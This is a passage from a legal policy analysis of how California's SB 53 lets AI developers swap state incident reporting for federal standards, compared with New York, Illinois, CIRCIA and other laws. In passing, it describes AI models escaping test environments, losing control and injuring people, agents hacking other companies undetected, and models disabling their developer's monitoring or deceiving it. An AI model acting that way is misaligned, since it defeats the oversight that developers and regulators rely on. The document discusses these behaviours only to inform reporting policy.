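New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws borrow heavily from SB 53, including its federal compliance route, but each makes important changes to that route.

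| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates a federal standard | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General |
| Wording of the power | "May" | "May" | "Shall" |
| Form of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Listing on the agency's website |
| Must the federal standard require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
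| State duties it can replace | Section 22757.13, on incident reporting | The 72-hour and 24-hour reporting duties | "This Act" |
| Must the developer send the state a copy of its federal report? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | Cal OES must revoke the designation | The office must revoke the designation | The agency must issue updated guidance |

#### New York requires a copy

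New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), closely follows California's. Unlike SB 53, it requires a developer that follows federal standards in place of state incident reporting to send the state copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". Cooley describes the mechanism as mirroring California's despite this difference.

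The extra work is small, because the developer sends an existing document to a second address. The New York office can still review incidents and include them in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. California might also learn of an incident this way, because the New York office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which the law does not limit to entities in New York.

The copy requirement applies only to reports that the federal standard requires, so if that standard omits a kind of incident, New York will not receive a copy of any report about it.

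New York's test for equivalence may also be slightly easier to pass. It compares the federal standard only with subdivision 3 of the reporting section, which sets out who must report, what and when, while California's test covers its whole reporting section. Because New York lists the four items that a report must contain in subdivision 1, a developer could argue that a federal rule requiring less detail is still equivalent there.

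The New York office has more power than Cal OES to settle such questions. According to Cooley, the office can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar general power.

#### Illinois asks for more and gives more

The enacted text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets a harder test. A federal standard must:

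- have incident-reporting requirements substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those in the Illinois act;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act;
- require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, on terms substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the act's.

A federal law that dealt only with incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York, but not in Illinois.

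The Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more standards that meet the test. If a qualifying standard existed, a developer would have a good argument that the agency had to list it. Cal OES, by contrast, can decline to designate a standard even if it meets every condition.

A developer that follows a designated standard is "deemed in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it meets the standard. Read literally, those words cover the published safety framework, the audits and the whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster reads them more narrowly, so that the federal standard replaces only the "corresponding requirements" of the state act. That reading is more sensible because the test does not require the federal standard to protect employees, and it would be strange if passing the test removed their protection.

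Illinois has a weaker safeguard than California if the federal government later lowers its standard. The Illinois agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website, but the act does not expressly say that this ends deemed compliance, and mentions only the developer's own withdrawal. The agency could argue that a document it has removed from the list is no longer a designated standard. California would not need that argument because its clause states that revocation ends deemed compliance.

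The Illinois penalties also have a gap. Fines apply to a developer that fails to report an incident "as required by Section 15", but the federal route is in Section 17. A developer that reported late under the federal standard would violate the act but could argue that no fine applied. California's Attorney General faces a similar problem but has a stronger case for a fine, because SB 53 puts the reporting duty and the federal route in the same section.

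The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill introduced in February, would have required much less of developers. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms caused by frontier models if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could have met the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety requirements, or by making an agreement with a federal agency that met certain terms. This resembles what OpenAI asked of Newsom in 2025, but SB 315 accepts neither substitute.

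#### One federal deadline, three state laws

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an ordinary critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states have the same 24-hour rule for emergencies.

The federal proposals now before Congress would have different results on the ordinary deadline alone, assuming that Congress left the state laws in force:

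| Federal deadline | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (Great American AI Act draft) | Matches | Too slow |
| Seven days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Stricter | Too slow |
| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | Stricter | Matches |

Suppose Congress passes a seven-day reporting rule that otherwise matches California's requirements, and Cal OES designates it. New York and Illinois decline to do the same because seven days is more than twice their limit. A developer covered by all three state laws has declared that it will use California's federal route. At 9 a.m. on 1 June 2027, after the danger has passed, it learns that it lost control of a frontier model, which then injured someone.

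- **4 June, 9 a.m.:** reports are due in New York and Illinois. Illinois requires the developer to report to both the state agency and the Attorney General.
- **8 June:** the federal report is due.
- **16 June:** a report to Cal OES would have been due, but the developer no longer has to send one.

Under the designation, California would have given up its report to save the developer one short form. New York's form requires the same four items as California's, so by 4 June the developer would already have written nearly everything Cal OES needed.

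The saving would be larger for a developer outside the other two laws. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but a widely available frontier model would probably qualify. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies building frontier models to comply with the strictest common state standard. If the center is right, 72 hours will become the normal deadline for most of them, regardless of what California accepts.

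A 72-hour federal rule would work better because California and New York could both designate it. A developer could then write one report for the federal government and send a copy to New York. Illinois would still require separate reports unless the federal rule also included audits.

### The federal cyber incident reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) also lets one report replace another. It will require organisations in areas such as health care, communications and defence to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

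Many of these organisations already report to another federal agency, so the law includes an exception for "substantially similar" reports. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* sets out the conditions in CISA's 2024 proposal:

1. The organisation must have a legal duty to report substantially similar information to the other agency.
2. The deadline for that report must be substantially similar.
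3. CISA and the other agency must have a "CIRCIA agreement" on sharing reports.

The first condition excludes voluntary guidance, which Cal OES can accept. The third condition makes CISA a party to every arrangement. Under CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), an agreement must still be in force, and the version CISA posts publicly must indicate that organisations can use the exception. A company could therefore check whether its report to another agency was enough.

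#### CISA still gets the report

The exception changes who sends the report to CISA. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, or sooner if its agreement with CISA requires it. These agreements must also ensure that CISA receives reports by CIRCIA's deadlines. If a bank reported to its regulator 60 hours into the 72-hour period, the regulator would probably have only 12 hours to pass the report on.

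A company that uses the exception must also keep certain data and records about the incident, according to CISA's *CIRCIA NPRM Overview* (2024). With those records, CISA could still investigate the details later.

In its 2024 proposal, CISA said it wanted so much information because it needs reports from many organisations to recognise patterns of attack and warn others early. Some commenters warned that too many reports would overwhelm the agency, but CISA was more worried about receiving too few.

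Congress could arrange this because both agencies are federal. California cannot order a federal agency to forward reports to Cal OES, although it could seek a voluntary agreement. New York instead requires the developer to send the copy.

#### More than four years without a final rule

CIRCIA cannot yet show whether the exception works, because organisations cannot use it until CISA issues the final rule. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, report the main steps:

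- **March 2022:** the President signed the law.
- **April 2024:** CISA published its proposed rule.
- **October 2025:** CISA missed the legal deadline for a final rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* describes as 18 months after the proposal.
- **May 2026:** CISA missed a later target.
- **July 2026:** the government set a new target of September.
- **1 October 2026:** the final rule went to the White House for review.
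- **10 November 2026:** the rule was still under review.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. There are no missed reports or enforcement cases to study under the exception.

A similar delay over a federal AI reporting rule would not interrupt reporting to California, because the state duty stays in force until Cal OES designates the federal rule as a substitute.

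#### What is known about duplicate work

There is good evidence that organisations face overlapping cyber rules, but not that the exception will fix the problem. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In it, representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors identified conflicting and redundant rules that made their work harder. A blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*, gives the example of a utility that must report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

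The overlap could affect many organisations. Poireault quotes an industry estimate that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 entities. They include 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense.

NAFCU, a credit union trade association, raised a more specific concern about the exception in *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*. It said that CISA wanted more detailed forensic information and follow-up reports than the credit unions' own regulator did. This difference could make it hard for credit unions to rely on a single report. The problem is less likely under SB 53, because California asks for only four basic items.

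Definitions have caused trouble under CIRCIA too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that CIRCIA still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Khan raised this as a warning about OpenAI's federal blueprint, which used the phrase "critical safety incident". SB 53 at least has a statutory definition, which Cal OES can compare with a federal one.

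The final rule may reduce some of the overlap. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements. But the text is not public. In October, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed harmonisation among the issues companies might want to raise with the White House.

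#### A federal report that a state cannot use

Another CIRCIA provision could matter for California. No court or regulator, including a state one, may use a report submitted to CISA as evidence in a proceeding. The same protection covers documents that a company creates solely to prepare the report. State public records laws do not apply to the reports. Investigators can still seek other records of the incident, such as ordinary system logs.

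If Congress included the same protection in an AI reporting law, and Cal OES designated that law, California's Attorney General could find it harder to enforce the federal standard. A developer that sent the federal government a late or incomplete report would violate SB 53, but the Attorney General might be unable to use the report to prove it. The case would then have to rest on other evidence, such as company records or an employee's testimony. Cal OES should therefore check how a federal law protects reports, as well as what it requires them to contain.

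### Deemed compliance in data-breach laws

State data-breach laws require organisations to tell people when someone gains unauthorised access to their personal information. Many treat an organisation as compliant if it follows certain federal rules. The laws of Virginia, New York and California show how much the effect of such a clause depends on its wording.

| State law | What federal compliance can replace | Does the state still receive notice? |
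|---|---|---|
| Virginia Code section 18.2-186.6 | The state's breach-notification duties, if the organisation follows its main regulator's notification rules | Not necessarily |
| New York General Business Law section 899-aa | A second notice to people already notified under certain federal rules | Yes |
| California Civil Code section 1798.82 | Rules on the content of the notice, for organisations that comply with federal health privacy rules | Yes, if the breach affects more than 500 Californians |

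Virginia's approach is the closest to SB 53 because following another regulator's rules can satisfy the duty to notify both the state and the people affected. In New York, an organisation need not notify the people affected a second time, but it must still notify the Attorney General and other state authorities. The RAISE Act takes much the same approach to AI incidents.

California's law is the narrowest of the three. A health insurer that follows the federal rules on the content of breach notices is exempt from California's content rules, but it must still meet the state's other requirements, including its deadline. Federal health privacy rules allow up to 60 days to notify the people affected, while California has normally allowed 30 since January 2026. An insurer that notifies people on day 50 could therefore meet the federal deadline and still be late in California.

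These laws also differ from SB 53 in that the legislature decided in advance which federal rules were good enough, so no state agency compares federal and state rules or has a duty to revoke its acceptance. If the federal rules become weaker, the legislature must amend the state law. Under SB 53, Cal OES can respond by regulation, but it must first notice the change.

Some evidence suggests that states can enforce a federal notification standard. In 2009, Congress gave state attorneys general the power to sue over violations of federal health privacy rules. Connecticut brought the first case the following year, against the insurer Health Net, which had taken about six months to notify people about a missing disk drive. The company settled for $250,000. Connecticut's power to enforce the federal rules came from Congress, while California's power under the federal compliance route would come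 from SB 53. The case also involved state law, so it is unclear how much each source of power contributed to the result.

### California's climate disclosure law

California has also agreed to accept federal reports on company emissions. Its Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, SB 253 of 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It directs the California Air Resources Board to let companies submit reports prepared for other national or international requirements, if those reports meet all of SB 253's requirements.

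The test is stricter than "substantially equivalent". A federal report that left out one required category of emissions would not be enough by itself. The company must also submit the report under the state programme, so California still receives the information.

The federal climate disclosures that companies might have reused for SB 253 were never required. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 but suspended it the next month while opponents challenged it in court. In March 2025, the commission voted to stop defending the rule. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would not have been a complete substitute, because it left out emissions from companies' suppliers and customers, which SB 253 covers, and did not apply to most private companies.

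California's programme continued without the federal rule. Its emissions regulation took effect only in October, so it is too early to measure how much work companies save by reusing reports. A company reusing a report under SB 253 saves only the work of preparing a second one, while a developer using SB 53's federal route can also stop reporting to the state.

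## Can federal action make California's reporting duties stronger?

A stricter federal standard can strengthen the reporting duty, but only for developers that choose to follow it. If Cal OES designated such a standard, a developer that declared its intent to follow it would have to do more than California's ordinary rules require, and failing to meet the standard would violate state law. Nothing would change for developers that stayed with state reporting. The Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to raise the duty for everyone. It had not done so by early December 2026, despite several proposals to strengthen the act.

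### The case that the clause strengthens reporting

Cal OES can accept only federal reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. If it applies that test carefully, a developer that follows a federal standard instead will still have to do nearly everything California requires, and may have to do much more, such as meet a 72-hour deadline or report a model's escape even if nobody is hurt.

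The clause can also make federal advice enforceable, even if Congress passes no law. For example, CAISI might publish guidance asking developers to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours. If Cal OES designated that guidance and a company declared its intent to follow it, a missed report would be "a violation of this chapter" under subdivision (i), as reproduced by Counsel Stack. This matters while the Trump administration prefers voluntary measures to regulation.

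If the federal rule is already binding, the clause adds a second enforcer. If a federal agency lacks the staff or the will to pursue a company, California's Attorney General could still act on the same missed report. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests it is willing to pursue a large developer.

Another argument for federal reporting is that a capable federal office could do more good with a report than Cal OES could. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security matters. They warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. But they recommend sharing information between governments, and SB 53 already lets Cal OES pass reports to the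 federal government. Their argument therefore supports informing both governments more than it supports replacing state reporting with federal reporting.

Finally, the clause offers Congress a model for joint reporting. Companies often argue for preemption on the grounds that state and federal rules make them report the same event twice. Under California's approach, Congress could set a national reporting rule, each state could accept it if it was good enough, and state law would stay in force. Ziosi and colleagues say in their Carnegie Endowment report that California's experience can give federal policymakers real-world evidence.

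### Why would a developer opt in?

All of these benefits except the model for Congress depend on the developer's consent. How much the clause adds and whether a developer would want it depend on whether the federal standard is stricter than California's and whether it is binding.

| Federal standard | What the clause adds | Would a developer opt in? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter and binding | One report can replace two, and California can enforce the federal rule | Possibly, but it saves little and risks a second penalty |
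| Stricter and voluntary | Guidance becomes enforceable | Rarely, unless it already follows the guidance or wants to prove its commitment |
| Weaker and binding | Nothing, because Cal OES cannot designate it | It has no such option |
| Weaker and voluntary | Nothing, because Cal OES cannot designate it | It has no such option |

#### A stricter, binding standard

If Congress required developers to report within 72 hours and left state law in force, every developer would have to obey the federal law whether or not SB 53 existed. The stricter duty would therefore come from Congress, not from SB 53's substitution clause. The clause would affect only the state report and the consequences of a breach.

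A developer that opted in could stop sending reports to Cal OES and would no longer have to decide separately whether an event met California's definition. Some companies might also value not disclosing an incident to a state agency.

The drawback is that a developer on the federal route could be penalized twice for the same late report. If it reported to both governments on day five, it would violate both federal and California law. On the ordinary state route, the same report would violate only federal law, because California allows 15 days.

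Suppose, hypothetically, that a large frontier developer expects to miss the federal deadline in one incident out of 50, and thinks California would win the maximum $1 million penalty in a quarter of those cases. Opting in would then add an expected $5,000 to the cost of each incident, before legal fees and bad publicity. In return, the company would avoid a form with four short items, most of which it has probably already written for the federal government.

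The calculation is different for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, because SB 53's fines do not apply to it. Opting in would therefore hardly burden such a company, but adding California as an enforcer would also put little extra pressure on it.

#### A stricter, voluntary standard

The clause could add the most here, because it would create an enforceable duty where there was none, but a developer also has the least reason to opt in. A developer that stayed out could keep to California's narrow list of incidents and 15-day deadline, and follow the federal guidance only when it suited, without penalty.

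There are a few reasons why a developer might still declare:

- It already has to follow the guidance for another reason, such as a federal contract.
- It wants customers, investors or officials to be able to rely on its promise.
- It hopes that accepting an enforceable standard will persuade legislators not to pass a more demanding law.
- New York and Illinois already require something similar.

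The last reason could become more important in 2027. From 1 January, developers covered by the New York and Illinois laws will have to report within 72 hours, so federal guidance with the same deadline would add little to their duties, though it would add more if it also covered harmless escapes.

Companies gain little by opting in, because SB 53 offers relief only from incident reporting. When Lehane wrote to Newsom in 2025, he asked for relief from state requirements in general in return for a company's commitments elsewhere. SB 53's narrower relief protects the act's other duties, but it also gives companies less reason to accept a stricter standard.

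A large frontier developer can also bind itself through its published safety framework, which must describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, according to the official digest in law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. If the company promised in its framework to follow federal reporting guidance, breaking that promise would be a listed ground for a civil penalty. It is less clear that the penalty section covers a breach of a standard adopted through the federal route. The framework is also harder to abandon, because the company must publish and justify a material change. Cal OES would still receive its ordinary reports.

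So federal guidance can be made enforceable in California without the clause, and for large developers another way may be better. The clause matters more for smaller frontier developers, which do not have to publish a framework, but they face no fine under either arrangement.

#### A weaker, binding standard

Cal OES could not designate a weaker federal law as a substitute for California's reporting rules, because the law would fail the clause's equivalence test. Developers would have to follow both sets of rules, but the clause itself would not add to their duties.

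The exception is a federal law that is slightly weaker than California's rules but "substantially" equivalent to them. A developer would have a reason to opt into that standard, because it could file one fewer report without taking on a stricter duty.

#### A weaker, voluntary standard

Cal OES could not designate weaker guidance either. A developer could follow that guidance, ignore it or mention it in its safety framework, but would still owe California the ordinary report, so the clause benefits neither the developer nor the state in this case.

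### Leaving after an incident

Even a developer that accepts a stricter standard can withdraw at any time. This could undo the benefit just when it is needed.

Suppose Cal OES has designated guidance that requires a report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment. On Monday, a developer on the federal route discovers a harmless escape that involved no deception. On Tuesday, the developer revokes its declaration. It has not missed the federal deadline, and California's ordinary rules do not cover the escape, so it could argue that it does not have to report the escape to anyone.

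The Attorney General could respond by citing the wording of subdivision (i). A developer's deemed compliance lasts "until" it revokes its declaration. The next paragraph, which makes failure to meet the federal standard a violation, has no such time limit. Read literally, it could still apply to incidents the developer discovered before revoking. The developer would reply that revocation must end both effects, since a company that has returned to state reporting should not have to follow the federal standard forever.

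Holding the developer to the federal standard for incidents it had already discovered would be a sensible compromise. Cal OES could write that rule into the designating regulation, though a developer might dispute the agency's authority to do so.

### Has Congress used the model?

California has influenced Congress mostly through SB 53's deadlines and list of incidents. The FRONTIER Act builds on that list, but its sponsors want it to override state reporting rules. The SAFE AI Act outline is closer to the cooperative model because it would let states keep stronger protections.

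Industry support for joint reporting is also ambiguous. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's global affairs chief, describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that eventually become a national standard. Lehane lists incident reporting among the core elements and says that federal and state efforts should reinforce one another, but he also warns against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. A company with those views could support either California's clause or a federal law that replaced SB 53.

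The clause could work as a model only if Congress decided to let state laws remain. If Congress also wrote a strong reporting rule, the stronger duties would come from that federal rule, and California's clause would help reduce duplicate work.

### What happens if California strengthens its own law?

Whenever California strengthens its reporting rules, federal standards must match the stronger rules, and Cal OES must revoke any designation that no longer qualifies. Widening the definition of a critical safety incident in section 22757.11 would have the same effect, because section 22757.13 requires reports of every incident the definition covers.

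Three possible changes show which federal standards could lose out:

| Change to California's rules | Federal standard that would probably fall short |
|---|---|
| Developers must report loss of control even if nobody is hurt | One that covers loss of control only if it causes injury |
| The ordinary deadline falls from 15 days to 72 hours | One with a seven-day deadline |
| Reports must explain the cause and the developer's response | One that requires only the date, reasons and a short description |

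#### The delay before the change reaches everyone

Any new requirements in the section might not immediately affect developers on the federal route, because those developers would be deemed to comply with them until Cal OES revoked the designation.

Suppose Cal OES has designated a federal rule that covers only incidents that cause injury. The Legislature then makes every loss of control reportable from 1 January 2029. On 10 January, two developers each discover a loss of control that caused no harm. The developer reporting under state law must report by 25 January, but the one following the federal rule can argue that it owes no report because Cal OES has not finished revoking the designation.

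The Legislature could avoid this gap by ending all existing designations on the day the new rules took effect. Cal OES could then redesignate any federal standard that still qualified. The Legislature could instead delay the new state rules until Cal OES had reviewed its designations, but that would give every developer extra time, including those that had never used the federal route.

#### Why the location of a new duty matters

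Subdivision (h) compares only the standards for incident reporting, so other improvements to SB 53 would not make its test harder for federal standards to meet. For example, a new duty to monitor models during training would not affect the comparison, because it is not a reporting requirement.

If the Legislature put that monitoring duty in section 22757.13, it could unintentionally exempt developers that meet the federal standard. Such a developer could claim deemed compliance with the whole section, including the monitoring duty, even though Cal OES would not have to check whether the federal standard required monitoring. The Attorney General could use the words "to the extent that" to argue against this claim. Putting the duty in section 22757.12 would be simpler, because the federal route does not apply to that section.

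#### Two definitions instead of one

Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois currently define a critical safety incident the same way. If California alone widened its definition, a federal standard could meet the other two states' definitions but not California's. California would learn about more incidents, but developers would lose some of the convenience of a common definition. Congress or the other states could restore a common definition by adopting California's.

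### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

By early December 2026, California had enacted two related laws, but neither appears to change what developers must report under SB 53. The other measures were requests, recommendations or bills.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status | Main relevance to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | 21 August | Company proposal | Monitoring models in training or testing for serious incidents |
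| SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | Enacted | Independent checks and an auditor registry |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | 18 September | Order to state agencies | A study of wider incident reporting |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | 18 November | Recommendations | Expanded incident reporting |
| AB 1, the ASSURE Act | 7 December | Bill | Changes that build on SB 53 |

SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models for risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The California Governor's executive order directs the Government Operations Agency to publish its requirements for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete its first tasks on auditors by 1 December 2027. These organisations might eventually find incidents that a developer missed, but their existence does not widen the definition of a reportable incident.

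#### OpenAI's request

OpenAI published its request on LinkedIn on 21 August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post as asking the state to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". The post defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections during model development.

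The request would fill a gap, because SB 53 does not require continuous monitoring and a developer cannot report an incident it fails to notice. But monitoring would not give Cal OES more reports unless the Legislature also required developers to report what they found.

OpenAI's definition is also narrow. It would cover a model that broke into another company and stole private data, but not one that only disabled its own developer's monitoring. The second request, for better protection against models bypassing internal controls, might help prevent that behaviour without making it reportable.

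SB 53 already covers incidents before release. Although the findings that ETO AGORA reproduces describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", the reporting form includes a question about internal use, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. The main obstacle to reporting a harmless escape is that the definition of an incident requires injury.

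Some critics questioned OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

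That objection has some force against a monitoring duty, which could require new staff, software and computing power. It is much weaker against a wider definition of a reportable incident, because filing a short report about an escape the company already knows about costs little, even for a small developer.

According to The Next Web, Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But the request came at a poor time, in the final days of California's legislative session, and four weeks later the Governor was still asking for advice on how to define an incident.

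#### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a broader change. The Governor of California summarised its recommendations as expanded incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of development and verified plans for shutting models down. The summary does not list the new reportable incidents or set a deadline. The Governor's order had asked for a definition covering the escapes that large developers had recently disclosed, which suggests that developers would have to report a loss of control even if no one had been injured.

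The recommended expansion of reporting would make the requirements that a federal standard must meet stricter. The recommended independent testing and shutdown plans would not, unless the Legislature made them part of the reporting requirements.

Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a floor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to act now by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Those powers would probably not let him change the reporting duty, because the Legislature wrote the definition into the statute.

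#### How a stronger reporting section could work

In a more detailed proposal, Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm. They would also cover unexpected information about dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, so a report would not require proof that a model had deceived its developer. They note that officials may need the report to find out whether deception occurred.

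They also suggest that developers send a short initial notice, then a fuller account after dealing with the incident. State officials would be able to investigate and to adjust the reporting rules as they learned more.

This flexibility would make the reporting system more useful but complicate the use of federal standards as substitutes. A federal standard with a fixed list of incidents would be hard to compare with a state duty to report surprising information. If Cal OES could revise the state rules itself, it might have to review every designated federal standard after each revision.

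California already has a slower way to update the act. The Department of Technology must recommend changes each year and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, can advise legislators on which companies the act should cover. If the federal government adopted a stricter standard, the department could recommend that California copy it. The Legislature could then apply the stricter duty to every frontier developer, including those that would never choose the federal route.

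#### The bills for 2027

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as a co-author. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the new bills, strongly endorsed AB 1 and said it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The endorsement was based on the expectation that legislators would fix the bill's technical problems.

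Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. Among other measures, it would set transparency requirements for frontier developers and limit the computing power they could use for AI research. Mowshowitz endorsed that bill too, arguing that calling for a federal bill instead was no longer credible.

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. If the Legislature widens the definition of a critical safety incident before Cal OES designates any federal standard, Cal OES will have no earlier designation to revoke, and federal standards will have to meet the stricter state requirement from the start.

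## Can the federal route weaken California's reporting duties?

California cannot lawfully replace its reporting duty with a clearly weaker federal one, but the federal route could still leave the state knowing less about AI incidents. The most likely loss is that Cal OES would stop receiving reports, because the statute expressly allows this. The other risks depend on how well federal and state agencies do their work.

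The fear that companies would use weak federal rules to avoid stronger state ones predates the clause. In early September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described OpenAI as asking Newsom for "a free pass to ignore California's regulations" for companies that followed looser rules. It also quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

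Under the enacted subdivision (h), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, Cal OES can designate only a standard that is substantially equivalent to section 22757.13 or stricter. If Cal OES designated a weaker one, it would exceed its powers, and a court could strike the regulation down.

Commentators have written little about the clause itself, so most of the arguments about how it could weaken reporting are inferences from the statute's wording. Several sources do discuss related problems, such as how hard SB 53 is to enforce.

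### California could stop receiving reports

Governments want this information because, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in their Carnegie Endowment report, acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks and letting government bodies check companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues also expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told the State Senate that the act would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical safety incidents.

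A report that goes only to a federal agency could serve these purposes nationally, but it would not help California's legislators or emergency officials unless someone passed it on.

#### Review and the annual report

If every developer moved to the federal route, Cal OES would receive incident reports only from the public, which it does not have to review.

The annual report to the Legislature could then become misleading, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Suppose developers report five incidents to Cal OES in 2029. In 2030 there are five more, but the developers responsible for four of them now report to a federal agency instead. The annual figure would fall from five to one, even though the number of incidents had not changed.

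Cal OES could reduce this problem by stating how many developers have declared that they will use the federal route. It could also count incidents it learns about from federal agencies, since the statute does not limit the annual report to incidents that developers reported to the state.

#### Detecting breaches

The federal route would make it harder for the Attorney General to notice a late or missing report. Cal OES ordinarily knows when an incident happened and when the report arrived, so a gap of several months would at least raise questions. A federal agency would hold both dates if the developer reported through the federal route.

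Incidents can also stay hidden for a long time. The Governor of California's September order referred to AI agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed one of those changes, the removal of contractors. The act now protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

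Other employees can rely on an older state law that bans retaliation against people who disclose legal violations. A contractor who discovered a missed report might have neither protection.

The Attorney General can also subpoena a company's records, as the OpenAI investigation shows, but first needs some reason to suspect a breach.

#### Emergency response

The state's immediate response to an emergency would probably suffer less. Developers already don't have to send California's 24-hour alert to Cal OES, and according to the committee's analysis, law enforcement may be better equipped to act quickly. An ordinary report can arrive 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, which is too late for an emergency response.

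The greater loss would be the chance to connect incidents and warn other people. The Governor of California (2026) described Cal-CSIC, the Cal OES centre that handles SB 53 reports, as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. State law (Counsel Stack's copy) also gives the centre a response team that leads cyber threat detection across California.

Suppose two developers each lose control of a model, and both models then injure patients by tampering with the same brand of hospital equipment. If both developers report only to a federal agency, Cal-CSIC may not learn of the pattern in time to warn other hospitals.

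Cal OES must also, as appropriate, analyse threats from generative AI to the state's critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*. Reports of real incidents would be useful for that analysis.

The loss would be more serious if the Legislature adopted the emergency shutdown power the Governor proposed in November, because officials cannot use that power on a model they do not know is dangerous.

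#### Could Cal OES insist on copies?

New York's legislature required developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. SB 53 does not specify whether Cal OES could impose the same requirement in a designating regulation.

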